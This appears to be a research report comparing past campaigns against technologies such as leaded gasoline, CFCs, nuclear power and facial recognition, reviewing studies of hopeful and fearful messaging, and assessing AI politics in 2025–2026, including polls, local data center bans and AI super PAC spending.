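In hindsight, the cancellation looks like a good decision. Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 ever entered airline service. Opponents of sonic booms won again in 1973, when the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The ban was still in place in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. By then engineers had found ways to make the boom much quieter, so a ban that suited the aircraft of 1973 may have become an obstacle to better ones.

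Opponents of human reproductive cloning wanted to prevent anyone from making a baby that was a genetic copy of another person. Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, cites these bans as a precedent because nobody has verified a case of human cloning in the nearly 20 years since.

Bans on human reproductive cloning are a weak precedent for AI. Most cloned animal embryos died, few people had a strong reason to want a clone, and infertile couples already had in vitro fertilization. The bans look sensible in hindsight largely because people gave up so little.

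### Leaded gasoline and the ozone layer

Opponents of leaded gasoline were right decades before they succeeded, and their campaign would have looked like a failure in 1960. Public health experts warned about the fuel in the 1920s, soon after companies began adding lead to make engines run smoothly. Companies sold it for another half century anyway, while it poisoned the air and damaged children's brains. The United States began removing lead in the 1970s. The arrival of catalytic converters helped, because lead ruins these exhaust-cleaning devices and carmakers therefore needed unleaded fuel. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars.

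The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, succeeded much faster. In 1974 environmental groups publicized a new hypothesis that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned some uses within a few years. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to make large cuts in CFCs.

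DuPont, a leading manufacturer, came to support the treaty after realizing that global rules would create a market for its substitutes. Harrison cites an estimate that the treaty would have been worth about $3.5 trillion to the United States, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. At that cost, the United States would have gained even if no other country had joined.

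### Facial recognition

Opponents of facial recognition have won bans quickly and then lost some of them. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments from using the technology, and several cities followed. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 but in 2022 let its police use facial recognition again to investigate serious crimes. Virginia tightly limited local police use of the technology in 2021 and relaxed the limits a year later.

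Some opponents won rulings but struggled to enforce them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems, several of them about facial recognition. Clearview AI sells police a tool for searching billions of photos taken from the internet. Several European regulators fined the company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no office or customers in Europe. In an early case of entrenchment, São Paulo officials defended the facial recognition cameras in the city's metro partly by arguing that abandoning them would cost more than keeping them.

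Whether the bans on police use of facial recognition were wise depends on the reason for them. In Detroit, a false match led police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, and the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the software. Better software weakens the case for a ban based on such mistakes, but not for one meant to stop the police from tracking everybody. New Orleans and Virginia changed their rules too recently for anyone to say confidently which side had the better argument.

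### Winning and being right

Harrison estimated how much protest contributed to several of these results. Each estimate is the chance of the result with protest minus the chance without it. The estimates are rough guesses based on two to four hours of research per case, and Harrison discloses having joined AI protests.

| Result | Estimated contribution of protest | How it looks in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
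| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering test | 30–60 percentage points | Unclear, because the test never happened |
| Europe's freeze on GM crops | 30–50 | Cheap for Europeans |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 | Poor, because of air pollution |
| National bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5–25 | Very good |

Protest seems to have mattered least in the case where opponents were most clearly right. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason to expect one. When the evidence of harm is strong, scientists and officials are likely to act even without protests. Protesters make the most difference when experts are divided or unconvinced, which is also when protesters are more likely to be wrong.

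The Harvard case shows that a successful campaign can stop research before anyone learns whether a technology would work. Researchers wanted to study whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. In 2021 they planned a trial balloon flight in Sweden that would have released no particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, wrote a letter demanding that they cancel it. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place.

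AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet through geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also block even small experiments, which makes safety hard to show and means people learn very little from the delay.

Regulators can also make opposition effective whether or not it is right. During the Covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts thinks this might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Medical ethics boards have long been wary of such trials, partly because of past scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. People blame regulators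 for approving something harmful but rarely notice when they refuse something good, so regulators have a reason to listen even to opponents with a weak case.

### What successful campaigns had in common

The successful campaigns against particular technologies had several advantages in common.

| Technology | Visible harm | Suppliers | Substitute | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Germany | Fukushima meltdown | A few utilities | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Federal government |
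| GM crops in Europe | None from the crops | Monsanto and a few rivals | Ordinary crops | European governments |
| Boeing 2707 | Sonic booms | One company | Slower jets | The Senate, which was paying |
| Leaded gasoline | Lead in children's blood | A few additive makers | Unleaded gasoline | National regulators |
| CFCs | Ozone hole | A few chemical companies | New chemicals | National governments |

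Every technology in the table had a substitute and few suppliers, and someone had the power to refuse it. A visible harm helped opponents, but the campaign against GM crops succeeded without one.

Losing campaigns may have met these conditions too, so a list of successful campaigns can't prove that the conditions produce victory. French opponents of nuclear power, for example, faced a single state-owned utility, their country could have burned more coal, and their government could have refused to build. They lost because the government wanted the reactors. The power to refuse helps opponents only when the person who holds it has a reason to use it, as Merkel did when the Greens were gaining votes.

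A rival industry can supply that reason. Fossil fuel companies and miners' unions wanted less nuclear power, and DuPont wanted to sell its replacements for CFCs. Rivals don't always side with the public interest. The World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), which draws on Juma's book, says that established industries often hold back solar and wind power.

The study by Pi and colleagues is better evidence on AI because it includes campaigns that failed. The campaigns that succeeded fastest were those where the harm was immediate, it was clear who was responsible, and the institution had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, the pandemic kept British students from sitting their exams, so an algorithm set their grades. Students protested, and the government used their teachers' grades instead. Pi and colleagues found three similar disputes, including one over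 a chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders, and all four ended within a year.

Opposition that was strong in one respect didn't make up for being weak in another. Google employees forced the company to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. They failed to stop Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, because its terms prevented Google from withdrawing. After a secret formula cut their Medicaid budgets, people in Idaho won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but the state still hadn't finished by 2026.

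People probably give protest too much credit for ending AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. Organizations had dropped 85% of them after putting them into use, and backlash or outside criticism played a part in about half. A survey in the paper also asked people who build AI about projects their employers had abandoned or should have abandoned. Of those 17 projects, 14 had development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, while only three raised ethical concerns. The survey was small, but it suggests that many AI projects end without public attention because they don't work well enough.

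### Which conditions AI meets

Opponents of a particular use of AI often have most of these advantages. If a city's software wrongly cuts people's benefits, the victims can come forward, the city can cancel the contract, and human caseworkers can take over the work. Harrison cites a count of 61 automated systems that Western governments canceled between 2011 and 2020, including some that detected fraud or predicted which children were at risk of neglect.

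Opponents of advanced AI in general have far fewer advantages. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful systems, which helps opponents, but anyone can download and copy some of the slightly weaker ones. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing the spread of one that already exists. By that reasoning, a campaign to prevent the next generation of AI has a better chance than a campaign to withdraw the current one.

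AI companies also have more to lose from restraint than companies did in some of the earlier cases. They can charge their customers directly, whereas much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which no utility could charge for. DuPont had new chemicals to sell instead, but AI companies have no substitute because nothing else does what the most advanced models do. Few large industries would clearly profit from stopping AI the way coal profited from stopping reactors.

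Regulators would find advanced AI harder to police than nuclear power. A company can't build a reactor secretly, but AI Impacts points out that a data center training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Partly successful opposition might also reduce the danger less. Half as many reactors produce about half as much nuclear waste, whereas a single AI system could cause a catastrophe if the most serious warnings are right. In that case, even restricting AI as strictly as the world has restricted nuclear power would not be enough.

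AI has not had an accident as famous as Chernobyl, but the campaigns against GM crops and geoengineering suggest that opponents may not need one. Timing is probably a bigger problem for them. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading research. Universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies with billions of dollars at stake. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as people come to depend on AI at work, in the military and in their personal lives, voters may resist attempts to restrain it.

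It proposes letting people keep using existing AI systems while governments restrict the development of more powerful ones. The public would then lose much less from restraint, because people could use the AI they already have in place of the AI they were giving up.

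## Whether hopeful visions or warnings move people to act

Governments are more likely to restrict powerful AI, or to share out its profits, if voters press them to. Psychologists rarely follow people long enough to see whether a message leads them to vote, donate or strike, so most experiments on hopeful and frightening messages measure what people say they intend to do.

### What imagining a better society does

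The sociologist Ruth Levitas argued in 1990 that a utopia, or imagined ideal society, can serve three functions. *Change* means people treat the utopia as a goal and work toward it. *Criticism* means they use it as a standard and judge their own society more harshly. *Compensation* means they escape into it for a while and leave their society as it is. Someone who reads that AI will cure most diseases might join a campaign to make the cures free, get angry about today's drug prices, or feel better for a while and do nothing.

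*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) tested whether imagining an ideal society makes people more willing to work for social change, more critical of their own society or more inclined to escape into fantasy. In one experiment, most of the 201 American participants wrote about their ideal society before filling in a questionnaire, while the rest only filled in the questionnaire. Those who had imagined a utopia scored 4.76 out of 7 for willingness to work for social change, for example by donating or volunteering, compared with 4.34 for the others. They were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to call it fair, but they were not measurably more inclined to escape into fantasy.

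A few minutes of writing about a utopia modestly increased willingness to act, by 0.34 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical utopia writer was more willing to act than about 63% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the writing had no effect.

In a further experiment with 197 people, the order of the description seemed to matter. People who described their ideal society, either alone or before describing the real one, became more willing to act. People who described the real society first were no more willing than those who hadn't imagined a utopia at all. The researchers think the cause is *mental contrasting*, in which people compare reality with the ideal and notice what is missing. The evidence for this is indirect, because describing the real society afterwards added nothing to describing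 the ideal alone. The researchers suggest that people make the comparison even when they aren't asked to.

Later results have been less encouraging. *What could be?* (Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) re-examined four experiments in which 1,078 North Americans had thought about economic inequality, climate change or gun laws, either in the future or in the present. The exercise had few significant effects. The paper then looked more closely at 509 people who had been asked to imagine a future in which the problem was solved, although some had imagined something ominous instead. The people most willing to act tended to describe a future that was fairer and that they thought possible, but they may have been more willing to act even before the exercise.

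Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues also mention an experiment in which imagining an ideal future left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but no more active. This is close to what Levitas meant by compensation. A review of the field, *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, concludes that utopian thinking can make people either more engaged with their society or more withdrawn from it.

### A green city and a high-tech one

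People in the 2018 experiments described their own utopias, which they presumably liked, whereas a campaign for AI-driven abundance asks people to adopt somebody else's. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared two ready-made visions, one of which looks a lot like the future Sam Altman describes.

The researchers asked some participants to imagine an ecologically friendly city with clean energy, no pollution and plenty of room for plants and animals. Its people have "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". Other participants imagined a technologically advanced city with immense sources of energy, where everyone has access to material wealth. Its computers and robots "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire". This prompt didn't mention AI by name. A third group described an ordinary day in their own lives.

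According to the manuscript of *Greens or Space Invaders*, 124 people took part in the first study and 288 in the second, all through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Green city | High-tech city | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the city, study 1 | 5.02 | 4.50 | – |
| Motivation to change society, study 1 | 5.13 | 5.08 | 4.73 |
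| Liking for the city, study 2 | 5.54 | 4.25 | – |
| Belief that ordinary people can help bring the city about, study 2 | 5.12 | 4.43 | – |
| Intention to take environmental action, study 2 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Commitment to the environment, study 2 | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Commitment to the economy, study 2 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |

In the first study, the two cities left people almost equally motivated to change society, and neither group differed significantly from the people who described an ordinary day. A difference appeared only when the researchers accounted for how much each person liked the city. In the green group, people who liked the city more were also much more motivated (an effect size of 0.89). In the high-tech group, the link was weak (0.26) and could easily have been chance. Both figures describe the link between liking and motivation within groups of about 40 people,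 not how much either city raised motivation.

The researchers also gave each person a $1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to four charities. The more people liked the green city, the more likely they were to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Liking the high-tech city didn't predict giving to any of the four, even though one was a cancer charity.

The second study found clearer differences between the groups. People who imagined the green city were a little under half a standard deviation more willing to do things like sign environmental petitions than people who imagined the high-tech one. The high-tech group was no more willing than people who had written about an ordinary day.

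The researchers explain this by *participative efficacy*, the belief that ordinary people's contributions can make a difference. Someone can hold this belief without expecting to win. They measured it by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Ordinary people can help realize this version of society". Agreement was 0.45 standard deviations higher for the green city. People who agreed more also tended to be more committed to protecting the environment, especially if they liked the city they had imagined.

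The gap in participative efficacy has two plausible explanations. First, earlier research found that people expect technology to keep advancing whatever they do, but expect the environment to get worse unless somebody acts. Second, most people can't design a robot, but anyone can join a campaign or buy less.

But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the high-tech city. A person inspired by robots has little reason to sign an environmental petition or support the Sierra Club. The researchers accept that their measures may have missed the kind of motivation this city produces, and suggest asking people whether they want to study or fund new technologies. The high-tech group scored highest on commitment to the economy, but not significantly. Motivation to change society in general was a fairer measure, and the averages on it differed by only 0.05.

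A campaign for abundance can also give its audience something to do. The high-tech prompt presented universal wealth as already achieved, but a campaign to tax AI profits and pay the money out equally to everyone would need voters, who might therefore feel that they mattered. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments didn't include such a vision.

### Whether people want the future on offer

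A utopia can't serve as a goal for people who dislike it, and participants gave the high-tech city lukewarm ratings. Many Americans seem to like the future that AI developers describe even less. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about outcomes that the developers would count as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. An AI-run future was viewed negatively by 67%, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

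These questions are more about work and control than about plenty. Someone can reject an AI-run world and still want cheap medicine and a shorter working week. Answers also depend heavily on whether a world without work makes people think of freedom or unemployment.

The same firm got similar answers when it asked about AI without mentioning jobs. In its January survey of 8,559 people, 69% said AI that became more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17% said it would be mostly beneficial, according to Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026).

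For an earlier survey, described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups keenest on having time to pursue their own interests, fewer than 30% saw this as a good thing. But the most popular answer to who should own the machines was that every citizen should own an equal share. People also preferred a government job guarantee to a universal basic income. So a campaign for abundance would probably do better to promise shared ownership and useful work than leisure and a monthly check.

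*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls Blue Rose's March 2026 report on AI a Democratic Party messaging document, because its last slide reveals that the aim was to find rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". The criticism predates the poll that Teslo describes, and a pollster with a partisan aim can still record answers accurately, but it is a good reason to want similar results from another source. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, offers one such result. It found that Americans fear AI will hollow out the meaning of work.

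An unpopular vision of utopia can turn people against those promoting it. Teslo describes a viral interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, calmly predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and live on welfare. Lin agreed that this would make people angry and said they should be. Opponents of AI could use the clip unedited to make their own case.

### Hope against fear

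*The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) directly compared hope and fear. The participants were Americans who accepted that human activity is at least partly responsible for climate change. Some imagined a future in which people had dealt with climate change, and others a future in which they hadn't. Both groups chose three pictures that matched the future they imagined, spent at least three minutes describing it, and then rated their intentions to protest, donate, sign petitions, vote and save energy.

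| What people did first | Intention to act, study 1 (413 people) | Intention to act, study 2 (440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a hopeful future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagined a frightening future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Thought about the climate today | – | 3.93 |
| Nothing | 3.63 | 3.35 |

The hopeful future did best in the first study. In the second, the frightening future did best, but thinking about the present did almost as well. All the differences are under half a standard deviation, and these averages alone are not enough to choose a campaign strategy.

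Imagining a good future made people more hopeful, and hopeful people were somewhat more willing to act. Fear was more strongly linked to the intention to act, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.48 in the two studies, compared with 0.23 and 0.18 for hope (1 would be a perfect match). In the second study, people who had imagined the hopeful future were also much less afraid than those who had thought about the climate today. A hopeful message can therefore lose some of the motivation it creates by making people less afraid.

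Health research supports using fear, within limits. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they also described an effective action people could take. Smokers can quit and parents can vaccinate their children, but a warning that AI may end humanity seldom comes with anything so simple to do. The high-tech utopia had much the same problem with participative efficacy.

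People's actions can also differ from their stated views. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but by less than 3%. Participants were also given a tedious task that would pay for real trees if they completed it. None of the interventions got people to do more of the task, and several got them to do less.

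Reading a letter from the future seems to do even less than writing one to it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalized letters about the climate on 1,654 people. The letters increased empathy but had no effect on policy support or donations, and a letter from the reader's own imagined future child did no better than one from a stranger. Each reader saw a good outcome and a bad one together, which the researchers suspect made the good one seem less achievable. Fernando and colleagues found that contrast helped, but their participants imagined an ideal themselves and compared it with the present. Most people who encounter a vision of AI-driven abundance only read it, as the participants in the letter study did.

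### Warnings about AI

Extinction warnings can change what people believe about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if developers continue unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, when 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds least. However, the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the survey measured beliefs rather than later actions.

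Campaigners who want people to act may do better to warn of nearer dangers. In the message test behind the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, 1,063 people responded to several kinds of warning about AI. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that extinction messages do poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. For a similar reason, Die Linke campaigned on software that manages workers.

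The Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, which both work on public campaigns and so have a professional reason to find out which messages work. But their test measured responses to messages rather than turnout at a protest. Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that an extinction warning can get enormous attention when an insider gives up a job to deliver it, an effect that a test of written messages can't easily reproduce.

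Concrete warnings create a different problem for people whose main fear is extinction. According to the paper, everyday worries will make AI a bigger political issue, and voters will then demand rules that reduce its risks more generally. But voters might demand only rules against the specific harms they were warned about. A law that keeps children off chatbots could satisfy worried parents without slowing the development of superintelligence. This isn't a problem for people whose main concern is children or jobs.

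Extinction warnings seem to raise concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, a finding that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Hoes and Gilardi.

### Belonging to a movement

Most of these experiments test one person alone with a screen. In *From imagination to activism*, Bleh, Masson and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed 169 participants before and after a week-long climate camp in Germany in 2019. They asked how clearly participants could picture a just and sustainable society and what they would sacrifice for the movement, such as most of their free time or a clean criminal record.

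People whose picture became clearer during the week generally didn't become more willing to make sacrifices (the correlation between the two changes was only 0.03). But they tended to identify more strongly with the movement and have more faith in what it could achieve, and both changes went with greater willingness. When both were included in the same analysis, only identification with the movement clearly mattered. Participative efficacy had no relevant effect in a second study, conducted at an online conference.

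This weakens the explanation that *Greens or Space Invaders* gives for the high-tech city's failure, at least for committed activists. They may care more about what the group can do together than about whether an ordinary individual can contribute. The study of the campers can't show that a vision would draw in new people, because it had no comparison group and the campers were a very left-wing group who had already decided to spend a week at a climate camp.

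It does suggest why the same message can have such different effects. When Hyundai's workers heard about the Atlas robot, they belonged to a union that could call a strike. Most people who saw Coxon's warning on X had no comparable organization and could do little more than share it.

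## What each stance has achieved in AI politics since 2025

In November 2026, Americans in dozens of communities voted directly on data centers. By then, supporters and opponents of AI had spent almost two years competing over laws, elections and public opinion. Their results are the best available evidence of what each stance can change in practice, but they are hard to interpret because Americans were also angry about prices and President Trump.

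### What Americans think of AI

More Americans dislike AI than like it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that chose respondents at random, and all five found this. It left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

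The gap between AI's critics and enthusiasts depends on how a poll words its question. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. The ratio of critics to enthusiasts was therefore almost six to one in Pew's poll but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many of Quinnipiac's 34% would probably have chosen a middle answer like Pew's if they had been offered one. A campaigner can truthfully cite either the 34% or the 9%.

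Americans have also become more worried. In 2021 only 37% told Pew they were more concerned than excited, according to Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026), although Pew described AI slightly differently that year. Tangermann blames the industry, which he thinks had an attractive story to tell about machines taking over drudgery but ruined it by alternately scaring and offending people. If he is right, the optimists' own mistakes did more to turn the public against AI than the critics' arguments did. But many people also tried AI in those years, and heard executives predict that it would take their jobs. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, and 5% expected it to add some.

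Worry about AI rarely decides how people vote. In September, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A month later, fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026). The economy came first, with 22%. Many of the people who would push Blue Rose's hypothetical button to stop AI evidently considered other issues more important.

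### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 local contests that Bonatesta (2026) counts in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Some of these results will affect construction much more than others.

| What voters did | Contests | Effect on construction |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Stops it in that community |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Stops large projects, or nearly all projects |
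| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Delays it |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on big projects or financial guarantees | 5 | Makes approval harder or changes the terms |
| Refused permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Blocks or delays those projects |
| Approved statements of opposition or rejected statements of support | 9 | None directly |

More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These votes mostly happen where somebody has already organized against a data center, so the results don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, but opposition there extends well beyond those communities. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new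 data centers, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, though its vote wasn't exactly for data centers. Residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments in general (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor had argued that a city of Harwood's size couldn't afford the reviews. They also wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center Applied Digital was already planning there.

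A town's ban also applies only within that town. If a developer has ten suitable towns to choose from and four ban data centers, it can build in the other six, and the country may end up with just as many. Bans reduce total construction only when good sites run short or a whole state adopts one.

Statewide limits on data centers now look possible. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, and the incoming governor of Texas wanted a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity (Hashim, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). But none of these governors takes office before January 2027, and Ohio's 200 or more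 existing data centers are still running.

### State laws and schools

Opponents of the industry won their biggest national victory in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. Many Republican governors had opposed the moratorium because they wanted to keep their states' powers, so the vote was only partly against AI. It left states free to write their own rules but created none itself.

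Trump then tried something similar without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* calls this a challenge to the will of voters in Democratic and Republican states alike. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's supporters still wanted Congress to act. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms upended that plan, according to Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026). Later that month, California proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors in AI labs, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). California could hardly have considered such rules if the Senate had kept the moratorium.

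Some school districts have acted more directly. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). It is unclear whether these restrictions help students. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban is hard to enforce on homework, though a school can easily reverse it if better evidence arrives.

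### Growth despite the backlash

Opposition has done little so far to slow the use of AI. Quinnipiac reported from its March poll that Americans' use of AI was rising while their views of it soured. People who dislike a technology will still use it if it saves them time or their employer requires it.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hashim and colleagues. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, so critics who expect the industry to run out of money could still be right. Even so, investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November.

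Anthropic has warned about AI more than any of its large competitors, and investors still bought its shares. This makes it harder to credit investment to hopeful messages. Investors need to believe that AI will make money, but not that everyone will share in the results.

The industry's other great success is federal policy. Besides attacking state laws, Trump has defended data centers against nearly all criticism. In September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026). His argument was about beating China, so while a campaign for abundance can claim some credit for making AI sound worth winning, the policy doesn't depend on anyone promising cheap medicine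 or a shorter working week.

### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry also tried to influence Congress through elections. Leading the Future, the Tech Right's network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million to promote light regulation. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

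Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

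After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), published a few days before the vote. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from his own staff. The network also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The competitive general election race it spent the most on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

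Hashim, writing for Transformer, concludes that the industry's PACs failed while safety PACs "won big". The claim about industry PACs is well supported, and even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The claim about safety PACs needs more caution, because Transformer favors strong AI regulation and its own coverage reportedly contributed to the backlash against Brockman's donation.

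Win rates are also easy to inflate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The same test should apply to safety groups. Public First lost its most expensive race, and most Republicans supported by either AI network lost too. In a year like 2026, a group could improve its record by backing more Democrats.

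These races are also weak evidence of whether voters like the idea of abundance, because they tested whether money could elect opponents of regulation. A hopeful campaign that promised voters a share of the profits might have done better, but nobody ran one on that scale.

### Bills, prices and party

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and people disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) attributes the results to many factors but singles out AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed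 on data centers.

The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about how federal agencies have handled AI and closer scrutiny of AI companies. The firm advises companies facing such scrutiny, so it has a reason to overstate it. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, although Trump would still have to sign them. Those standards would be a far larger achievement for the critics than any local ban, but as of early December they are still a forecast.

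Utility bills make it especially hard to tell what voters were opposing. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up their bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on doors. In 2025 Abigail Spanberger was elected governor of Virginia after promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. In Georgia, Democrats took control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

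A voter angry about a $40 increase in the monthly bill might welcome a data center that paid for its own power plant, but a voter who fears superintelligence wouldn't. Although they voted the same way in November, a developer could split them by offering compensation. A safety law would similarly split people who think AI is fake from people who think it is lethal.

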